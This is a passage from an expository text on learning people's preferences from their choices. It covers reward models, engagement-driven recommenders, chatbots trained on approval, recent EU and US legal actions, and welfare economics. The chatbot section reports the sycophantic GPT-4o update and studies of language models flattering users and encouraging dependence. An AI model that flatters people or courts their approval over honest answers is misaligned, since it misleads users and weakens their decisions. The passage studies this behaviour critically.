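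They also proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and assuming that order doesn't matter, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking can differ from a direct vote. Suppose 53% of raters prefer a detailed answer to a brief one. Against a third, rambling answer, the brief one wins 95% of the time and the detailed one 80%. The brief answer's average is then 71% and the detailed answer's is 66.5%, so the reward model ranks the brief answer higher, although most raters prefer the detailed one.

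The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students about college, and most of its users are well off. Suppose 80% of them slightly prefer essay tips (worth 1 point) to information about grants for poorer students (worth 0), while the other 20% value the tips at 1 and the grant information at 20. The grant information averages 4 points and the tips 1, but the tips win 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant information.

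When hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's score, as a rater's passing moods might, the reward model still ranks answers by their average utility. This guarantee doesn't cover a taste for confident wording, which raises the scores of confident answers only. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons affected by hidden context, however many comparisons it has.

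A partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one such model, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness ratings and 77% on the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% on the two combined, a sign that something unseen was affecting the ratings. Another version, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model, and was only two points less accurate on helpfulness. But a wide range doesn't show whether raters disagreed, answered different questions or reacted to the presentation, and a bias that affects all raters equally wouldn't widen the range.

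### How each learner copes with frames

A learner that treats human errors as random noise infers people's preferences from whichever wording its data use. Mixing the wordings makes it less confident but not correct, because the preferences it infers then depend on how often each wording appears.

In principle, an agency-based learner handles defaults unusually well. If an employee leaves her pension contribution at the default 3%, the learner treats this as almost no evidence that she wants 3%, as with the refused swaps. If she fills in a form to change the rate, the learner treats this as slightly stronger evidence that she wants the new one, which resembles Goldin and Reck's reliance on people who choose against the frame. In the disease problem, the learner correctly doesn't infer an attitude to risk, provided that its goals can't refer to the wording. Nobody has tested any of this on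 real choices.

An explicit-bias learner is the best choice if the frame is recorded. Goldin and Reck's method is a simple version, and it gives useful answers about the pension plan without a detailed theory of why people stick with defaults. But purchase and click records often leave out what the page looked like, and without that the learner can't separate the frame from the preference.

Even with a perfect record of someone's choices, a learner must be able to conclude that the person has no settled preference. If a health official prefers the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other, an assistant that can't draw this conclusion would decide for her by choosing the wording. The assistant could avoid this by showing her both descriptions, asking again, and telling her if her answer still depends on which came first.

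## Do recommender systems built for engagement learn compulsion as a preference?

A video app chooses what to show people, records how they respond, and uses that record to choose what to show next, so it influences the choices it learns from. Systems like this already act on the inferred preferences of billions of people, so the mistake about the smoker has a large-scale counterpart.

### How clicks become a score

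When Leo opens a video app, software narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates. A model predicts how likely he is to click each one and how long he would watch it. The app combines the predictions into one score per video, shows him the highest scorers, and adds his response to the data that train the next version of the model.

YouTube engineers described one such model in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). The model gives each video a score s, and training adjusts the scores until exp(s) roughly equals the time people are expected to watch. Suppose YouTube shows a video 100 times, and 10 people watch it for 6 minutes each. The method divides those 60 minutes by the 90 times people skipped the video, which gives 0.67 minutes, close to the true average of 0.6 minutes per showing.

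The score s plays the same role in this formula as utility does in the Boltzmann formula. If people watch one video for twice as long as another, its score is ln 2, or about 0.69 points, higher, whatever made them keep watching. An app that ranks videos this way is in effect a noise-based learner, though the engineers didn't claim to measure what people value.

Suppose Leo plays 60% of the clips he sees of strangers arguing and 30% of the cooking lessons, and afterwards regrets watching most of the arguments. With β = 1, the inferred gap is ln(60/40) − ln(30/70), or about 1.25 points in favour of the arguments. Unlike the learner that watched the smoker, the app also changes its user's surroundings. It fills Leo's feed with arguments, so he gets fewer and fewer chances to pick a cooking lesson.

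YouTube switched from counting views to counting watch time in 2012, because view counts rewarded misleading titles. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time corrects well for false beliefs, since viewers who find that a title was misleading leave within seconds. It doesn't correct for compulsion, because people who can't stop watching produce the most watch time.

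Social networks combine several signals to rank posts. In 2023 Twitter published the weights in its ranking formula, which included 0.5 for the predicted chance of a like, 13.5 for a reply and −74 for negative feedback such as asking to see less. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply would score 0.1 + 0.07 = 0.17. An infuriating claim with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would rank higher, at 0.01 + 0.41 = 0.42. Replying to object to a post therefore counts in favor of showing that person similar posts.

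Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* suggests that a recommender system works against its user if it behaves as though it were maximising a measure that depends on people acting against goals they chose on reflection. This can be true even if nobody designed the system with that intention.

### The bowl of crisps

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would arise even at a company that cared only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps that a guest has absent-mindedly emptied. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If it had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

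The model gives each user an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2, like those of a dieter choosing between a donut and kale. If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly what will happen if it does.

The model needs four numbers. An item is worth v to the user while he is still interested, and spending the same time elsewhere is worth W. After each item there is a probability q that he is still interested, and p is the probability that an item hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call p moreishness. On average,

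value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items he wants and the second covers the items he watches after he has had enough, but the platform observes only the length.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. Leo then wants 10 items per visit on average and gains 0.5 points from each. He loses 1 point on any item after that, because he could have been doing something else.

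| Moreishness (p) | Items he wants | Extra items | Length of visit | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | Stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tunes its content for long visits will raise moreishness to 0.833, where Leo is only just willing to open the app. If moreishness goes any higher, he quits, which would puzzle a company whose engagement figures had climbed until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the setting with the longest visits gives the user zero value.

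He may also watch 15 items because he enjoys them. If better videos hold his interest for 15 items instead of 10, and none of them hooks system 1, he gains 7.5 points. So a visit of 15 items could be worth 7.5 points to him or nothing.

With these numbers, a longer visit leaves Leo worse off whenever more than a third of the added items are unwanted. Each wanted item adds 0.5 points and each unwanted one subtracts 1, so the gains and losses cancel when there are twice as many wanted items as unwanted ones.

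Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content may also be better. Suppose each item's value rises by 0.4 points as p goes from 0 to 1. Leo is then best off at p = 0.5, where visits last 11 items and are worth 6 points to him. Engagement is a fair guide to his welfare up to that point, but the platform can keep lengthening his visits to almost 19 items, by which point the visits' value to him has fallen to zero.

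Suppose switching off autoplay lowers p from 0.8 to 0.5. Leo's visits become four times as valuable to him but shrink from 14 items to 11. A team running an ordinary product test based on time spent would see a 21% drop and mistakenly switch autoplay back on.

The model may understate how badly users fare. It assumes that Leo can estimate what a visit will be worth and will stay away if the value is negative. If he wrongly expected to stop when he had had enough, he would keep opening an app with a moreishness of 0.9 and lose 4 points every time. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out how past use changes later desire, which is central to most accounts of addiction.

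### Why not just recommend better things?

One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's postal DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

Anwar and colleagues give each item an enrichment u, which is what the person gets out of it, and a temptation t, which is its pull at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest value of

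λ × u + (1 − λ) × t

where λ is the weight they give to enrichment when choosing. They can always pick something outside the platform instead.

Take a viewer with a λ of 0.3 and these made-up options:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Good drama | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Clip show | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

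If the platform recommends only the documentary, she scrolls the other app instead and gets 1 point of enrichment. If it recommends the drama, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the drama and the clip show, she watches the clip show and gets 3. On the plane there is no other app, so she watches the documentary when it is the only recommendation. For a student who should be revising for an exam, it may be best to recommend nothing.

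To find u and t, the platform can compare what people choose with how they rate it. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings also mix enrichment and temptation but give enrichment more weight than choices do, because rating takes more thought. If ratings give enrichment a weight of 0.8, the viewer rates the documentary at 7.6 and the clip show at 4. The platform can calculate the numbers in the table from the two sets of scores if it knows both weights. If people rated as impulsively as they chose, the ratings would give the platform no new information.

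Anwar and colleagues' recommender beat others that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The film data can't confirm that it enriched anyone's life, since nobody has measured that. They say the approach suits Netflix or YouTube better than feeds like Instagram's, where users have practically consumed a post by the time it appears.

### The cost of training your own feed

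Users can try to correct the system by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile.

One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 points to her and one of the singer's songs 8. The singer keeps her listening for longer, and most other users want the singer, so the app offers her the singer first. She can teach it otherwise by refusing. That costs her 8 points now and gains her 2 on every later recommendation, so she needs to care about at least four later ones. Counting the current one, the horizon she needs is

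10/(10 − 8) = 5

If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, the horizon would be 20. Users therefore have the least reason to correct the system when its suggestions are only slightly wrong. A listener who doesn't look that far ahead plays the singer every time, so the app gets no signal to stop suggesting the singer. Nora, who takes 6 points today over 10 tomorrow, would be poor at looking that far ahead.

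A button that takes a little effort to press can help, because it lets a user signal her dislike without giving up everything she enjoys. If the singer keeps the listener for twice as long as calm music does, and she loses 1 point by pressing the button, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. But Shirali assumes that users know what they want, that a person's reflective side decides each time whether to start, and that the algorithm accurately models what every type of user is doing. Real users may get tired of pressing buttons that seem to do nothing.

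### How much use is compulsive?

The best-known estimate comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their phone use. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and stayed lower for weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that these apps form habits.

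Another randomly assigned group got no payment but could set daily limits on their own use, which took effect the next day. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The limits are commitment devices, like the smokers' deposits in the Philippines. A platform that recorded them would have evidence about its users that watch time can't provide.

Allcott and colleagues use their results in a model of habit and self-control to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their model, and they collected the data in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. If it is about right, Leo would choose to keep more than two thirds of his screen time. An engagement learner goes wrong because it can't distinguish that time from the rest.

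People can use a product more than they value it because others use it, not only because they lack self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59. But when the researchers proposed that everyone at their university leave together, the students would on average have paid about $28 to make it happen. Many were on TikTok because the others were, so a learner with a perfect model of impulsiveness would still have counted their hours there as enjoyment.

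For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed several hundred Twitter users a mix of tweets in early 2023. The engagement algorithm had picked some for them, and the rest were the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Among the political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest tweets, and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%.

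In a study by Milli and colleagues, users said the political tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer those tweets to the ones shown in date order. Across all subjects, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a tolerable guide to preference for much of what people read. Re-ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more praise of their own side.

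A learner that influences people can also change the evidence it will later use. In a 2023 field experiment, reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's views on some issues to the right, but switching it off didn't move them back, apparently because users had started to follow conservative activists and kept following them. Anyone who treated the accounts a person follows as their considered choices would mistake some of the algorithm's earlier influence for the person's own preferences.

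### Asking people, and giving them buttons

YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars. According to Goodrow, it counts only videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and since few people answer, it trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given.

This is an improvement for someone like Leo, provided he admits in a survey that he didn't like the arguments. But people who fill in surveys may differ from those who don't. Respondents may also describe the viewer they would like to be, and a platform that relied on their answers would recommend a film of nearly four hours, such as *Lawrence of Arabia*, to someone with 20 minutes to spare. The predictions also hide whatever the survey missed.

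Companies rarely publish such tests, so the most useful summary is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), in which Tom Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop of industry and academic researchers. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement improves retention, and that adding survey answers or measures of quality improves it further. Changes to ranking seldom had a measurable effect on users' overall satisfaction or well-being. Platforms tend to keep the remedies that improve retention, and would soon drop one that made people happier but also made them leave.

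Buttons give a clearer signal than surveys, because the person is rejecting a particular item. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, a 0.4% chance of negative feedback would take 0.3 points off the infuriating post and put it below the holiday photo. But Cunningham and colleagues report that few people press the buttons, though the presses that do happen agree well with survey answers.

Platforms may also give the buttons too little weight. The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls in 2022 with data from more than 22,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations of similar videos, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. YouTube objected that its controls don't block whole topics, because doing so could trap people in echo chambers.

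### Return visits, and approval from opponents

People may scroll on impulse but decide more calmly whether to come back tomorrow. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Arpit Agarwal and colleagues use this distinction to model how each item a user consumes can raise or lower the rate of later visits, with an effect that fades over time. An item that produces a long session but few later visits was probably tempting, while one that brings people back was probably useful. They prove that, if the model is right, enough data can distinguish tempting items from useful ones, and they confirm this on simulated users.

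In a 2021 essay defending Facebook, Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that keeping someone online for an extra 10 or 20 minutes would defeat its own purpose if that person became less likely to return. This is true, but return visits don't guarantee that a user benefits. In the Kleinberg model, Leo still comes back at a moreishness of 0.833, but he gains nothing from it. Agarwal and colleagues' method is a stricter test because it considers how much each item changes how often users return.

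A System-2 recommender could be badly wrong about habits, because it treats return visits as evidence of what a user values. A smoker's daily trips to the kiosk are a symptom of addiction. Notifications make the problem worse, because a visit prompted by one may be as impulsive as anything the user does afterward. If Leo opens the app with little reflection, the recommender would mistake his compulsion for a preference, even with better statistics.

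Bridging signals measure whether people who usually disagree both approve of something. X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, uses one. Its algorithm estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater and the note sharing a viewpoint, removes that part, and publishes the note only if enough approval remains. A note that 65% of both camps find helpful does much better than one that 90% of one camp and 10% of the other find helpful. Facebook has used a similar signal to rank comments.

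Bridging deals with hostility but not compulsion. Both camps may be equally unable to stop watching the same clips, and bridging can't distinguish that shared error from common ground.

Outsiders can also rank posts by their content. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues gave 1,256 X users a browser extension during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when those posts were moved down and colder when they were moved up. Kleinberg and colleagues had pointed out that even a well-meaning browser extension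 would have to rely on engagement if it had no other signal. This extension used the content of posts, but the researchers rather than the users chose what counted as hostile.

An agency-based learner might be surprisingly good at inferring preferences from how people use feeds. It would treat an evening of swiping, like the refused mug swaps, as hardly any evidence of a goal, but would treat tracking down an obscure lecture as stronger evidence. Nobody appears to have built one for a real platform.

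### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot's users don't only scroll. They can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which sounds like the explicit feedback that recommenders lack.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

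Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while 60% of users would approve of the honest answer and 90% of the flattering one. If the approval rate is added with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher, 1.0 to 0.85. At a weight of 1.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.75 to 1.6. The ranking switches at a weight of 1, even though nothing about the users has changed.

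The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and trial users seemed to like it, so neither check caught the problem. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It gave the average rating more weight than the testers' warning, as a learner that treats human error as random noise would.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the preference for flattery is quite general. The 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those answers as better, trusted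 the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

Here the explicit rating and the wish to return both pointed towards the worse answer. Anwar and colleagues' method relies on people being more reflective when they rate than when they choose, but a person who has just been told that he was right is not in a reflective state of mind. He mistakes agreement for good advice, an error similar to the homeopathy patient's. If someone showed him how the friend he quarrelled with had felt, he might well change his rating.

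Evidence on dependence is less clear. In a 2025 trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people used voice or text, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users it claimed that month.

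When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some of them missed a useful tool and others seem to have missed a friend, but a record of who switched back doesn't show which reason each user had.

Shirali uses a therapy chatbot to show how engagement can conflict with a patient's interests. A mode that keeps validating what the patient says may lengthen conversations and delay progress. The patient can decide to stop using that mode, but once a session has started, his impulses mostly determine how long it lasts.

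### Courts and regulators

European regulators have gone furthest in challenging the assumption that people want what they keep using. In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender as features that may break the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission thinks these features can put people into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

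A third finding, on 6 November, is about how the recommender learns. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they prefer. It also says that the "not interested" button does little to reduce harmful recommendations. TikTok replied that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can still respond. They could be fined up to 6% of annual worldwide revenue.

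In the United States, the pressure comes mostly from lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) puts the damages at $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies have appealed.

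More than 3,300 similar claims are pending in California's state courts, and over 1,000 school districts have also sued. The second such trial was due to start at the end of October, with two teenagers as plaintiffs. Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other during jury selection, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap, the last remaining defendant, then settled too. No appeals court has yet ruled on the March verdict, and a settlement doesn't establish that a company did anything wrong.

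The largest change so far is Meta's agreement in August with nearly every American state. Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026) gives a maximum of $16.7 billion over ten years, and Cyprus Mail says up to $18 billion. If a judge approves the agreement, teenagers' accounts would by default allow two hours a day, excluding messages and long videos, and lock between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent could lift either limit. Meta would also have to offer teenagers a feed without personalised ranking. In the terms of the Kleinberg model, the limits would end some visits that users can't end themselves, but they would also cut off a teenager who was enjoying a good conversation in the comments.

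The platforms deny that they designed their products to addict anyone. They also argue more broadly that use reflects choice, as Clegg did in an essay saying that people's own actions largely shape their feeds. Some evidence supports this view. Allcott and colleagues attribute less than half of social media use to self-control problems, and Milli's participants overall slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose.

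The Digital Services Act entitles users to a feed that isn't personalised, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to a Commission official's figure reported in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. TikTok could also cite this as evidence that users prefer personalisation. But the personalised feed is the default, and the pension plan showed how many people a default can move. Even users who would end up with the personalised feed whichever feed was the default may not value it, just as Leo may not value the arguments he would find his way back to.

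Regulators and plaintiffs are beginning to raise the same questions about chatbots. European regulators are looking at features that keep people engaged with AI services, according to Spider's Web's *Unia uderza w uzależniające aplikacje. Skończy się bezmyślne przewijanie* (2026), a Polish report that cites Bloomberg. In the United States, several state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over the risks that ChatGPT's design may pose to children, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health*. The same report says parents have sued Google over their child's psychological crisis after conversations with Gemini in Google Classroom. Google says it is reviewing the case.

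## Who decides that a choice was a mistake?

If endless feeds put people into "autopilot mode", as the European Commission thinks, then people don't really want some of what they watch. The verdicts on the smoker, Nora and the pension savers rest on the same sort of claim. The smoker's habit counts as a mistake because he would disown it if he were informed and had reflected on it. But somebody had to choose that test, and nobody can show from his behaviour that it is the right one.

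### Keeping only the choices that agree

Behavioural welfare economics studies what makes people better off when their choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) call one option better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. Conditions are things that may change a choice but shouldn't matter to somebody judging it, such as the wording, the default or the time of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel use this cautious test instead of trying to work out what the person really wants.

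They separate conditions from outcomes by asking what would change if somebody else did the choosing. If an assistant picks a red car for Nora, the car is still red, so its colour is part of the outcome. But the car was not "chosen by Nora on the spot", so that description is a condition.

A student might want at least $7.12 to give up a mug he owned, but prefer any sum above $3.12 to a mug if he had neither. This rule ranks the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, and does not rank it against the sums in between.

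Bernheim and Rangel prove that a series of improvements under this rule never leads back to where it started. They also prove that any rule that gives more answers will sometimes overrule a choice the person made. To settle the cases this rule leaves undecided, an assistant therefore has to overrule some of the person's choices, and it needs a reason for overruling one choice and not the other.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain get hurt because they look left before stepping off the kerb, not because they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore those choices and rely on the ones the visitors make when they are paying attention to the traffic. The evidence of misunderstanding could be a brain scan, a simple test of knowledge, or the person's own statement that they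 overlooked something.

This works for the patient who trusted homeopathy, because a learner can discard the choices he made before he read the trials. It works for the smoker only if his cravings are false forecasts, as Bernheim and Rangel think, rather than real interests, as Ainslie thinks.

### Six or ten, once more

Nora understands what the 6 points and the 10 points are. She chooses the 10 a week ahead and the 6 on the day, so the rule can't rank the two choices.

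Raising the later reward helps surprisingly little. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, Bernheim and Rangel prove that plan A is better than plan B only if

A's value with weights (b × δ)^t > B's value with weights b × δ^t

where t is the number of days until each reward, and today's rewards have a weight of 1 on both sides. With Nora's b of 0.5 and δ of 1, a reward in eight days is divided by 256 on the left, while 6 points in seven days count as 3 on the right. The later reward therefore has to exceed 768 points before the rule prefers it to 6 points a day earlier.

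The threshold is so high because the rule covers every possible schedule of offers, including perverse ones. If the later reward is 700, somebody could offer Nora 351 on day 7, which she would take rather than wait a day for 700. On day 6 they could offer her 176, which she would take rather than wait a day for 351, and so on down to about 5.8 on day 1. If she foresees all this today, she knows she won't hold out for the 700 and expects only the 5.8, which is worth 2.9 to her now. She would rather lock in the 6, which is worth 3. She therefore picks 6 points with 700 available, and one such case is enough to block the ranking.

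Even with a milder bias, the rule works poorly over long periods. If someone discounts everything that isn't immediate by 5%, a reward a year away would have to be about 135 million times as large as a reward today for the rule to rank it higher. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their rule may therefore be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement.

The result also depends on when the record begins. If it begins on the day Nora can have the 6, no earlier choice conflicts with taking it, and the rule ranks the 6 as better for her. If it begins a week earlier, the rule gives no answer.

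### Siding with the patient self

Many economists prefer the long-run criterion, which sets b to 1 and keeps only δ. It always gives an answer. In Nora's case, the answer is that she is better off with the 10 and the assistant should help her get it. Gruber and Köszegi used it to work out how much a cigarette tax would help smokers.

One argument for favoring Nora's patient preference is that she holds it more often. She prefers the 10 on each of the seven days before the offer comes due, and the 6 on only one day. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that the result depends on what you count. If you count the choices she actually faces, most may be made on the spot, which would favor her impatient preference. The majority can also be wrong, since a person may see most clearly in a rare condition. Someone could argue that people understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and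 concrete, and that a plan made a week ahead is too abstract.

Temporary states such as hunger can affect even choices made in advance. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who let workers choose a free snack for a set time the following week. Workers were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, although the snack would arrive at the same time. A learner that favored choices made in advance would still have to decide whether to favor those people made when hungry or those they made after eating.

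Bernheim and Rangel find a more surprising argument for the patient self. They count only single, fully binding choices and ignore decisions made in stages. On day 0, Nora would pay a small fee to lock in the 10. On day 7 she can't choose whether to have paid that fee a week earlier, so no later choice conflicts with paying it, and paying it ranks above waiting for the 6. They show that for an ordinary budget spread over time, this approach leaves only the plan the person would pick on the first day, which is close to the long-run criterion if that first day is short.

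The proof is sound, but the later Nora loses because she has no say about the past, which is a weak reason to think she is wrong. If she had a say, she might resent the fee.

### Is there a rational person underneath?

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who modelled the effort of resisting temptation, reject the search for mistakes in people's choices. In a 2008 defence of what they call "mindless economics", they argue that economists who say someone is better off with x mean only that the person would choose x. On this view, a smoker who pays to avoid cigarettes simply prefers a menu without them. A Boltzmann learner's estimate that the smoker prefers smoking by 2.2 points is then not wrong about his welfare, though it may still predict his choices badly in new situations.

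This view keeps experts from declaring that a person's choices don't count. But the smoker chooses the deposit contract in the afternoon and the cigarette at midnight, and an assistant can't serve both. Bernheim and Rangel say that a utility function fitted to both choices can't settle which one to serve, because it only restates them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, go further and argue that choice alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data on perfectly rational people.

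Most behavioural economists instead try to correct the choices, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. One proposal that Infante and colleagues discuss is very close to an explicit-bias learner. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker suggest fitting prospect theory to the answers, removing the loss aversion and the distorted probabilities, and using what is left to choose the treatment. This assumes that the patient's extra dread of losses is a bias, which is the point in dispute.

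Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an inner rational agent, a perfect reasoner with complete preferences who is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found evidence of the faulty psychology but not of this agent. Dividing the mind into system 1 and system 2 doesn't supply one either, because system 2 may have evolved to help system 1 with hard problems and may not have complete preferences of its own.

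"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but reasoning may not be able to tell him how to weigh one against the other. If it can't, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Joe's choice then isn't a mistake that preference purification could correct. If rationality did require SuperReasoner to settle on a fixed preference, he might have to pick one arbitrarily, which would tell us very little about Joe.

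The objection is convincing for cake and for the disease problem, where there is no reason to prefer one wording over the other. It matters less for the smoker. Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are uncontroversial, such as paying more for identical electricity, and that a model with two modes may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends preference purification without assuming an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well the person reasons. A smoker who believes that he should quit, intends to quit and lights up anyway has attitudes that don't fit together, and we can say so without supposing that there is a second person inside him. However, the inconsistency shows only that he should change something, not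 what he should change. He could also become consistent by giving up his wish to quit.

### What reflection can decide

Reflective endorsement, the test used so far, leaves the judgment to the person who made the choice. It fits the cases well, because on reflection the smoker rejects his smoking, the patient rejects his pills once he accepts the trial results, and the woman who keeps kosher doesn't reject her diet.

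But the result depends on what goes into the reflection. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", count a decision as bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The last condition decides Nora's case in advance, because it assumes that her wish for the 10 is her real preference and her wish for the 6 is an impulse to be controlled. The way people are informed can also change the result. A smoker might reach one conclusion after reading a table of death rates and another after spending a day on a cancer ward, though both would inform him.

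Reflection may also have no natural stopping point. Someone might change their mind after an hour's thought and change it back after a month's. A learner would have to decide how much reflection is enough, or accept that there may be no answer.

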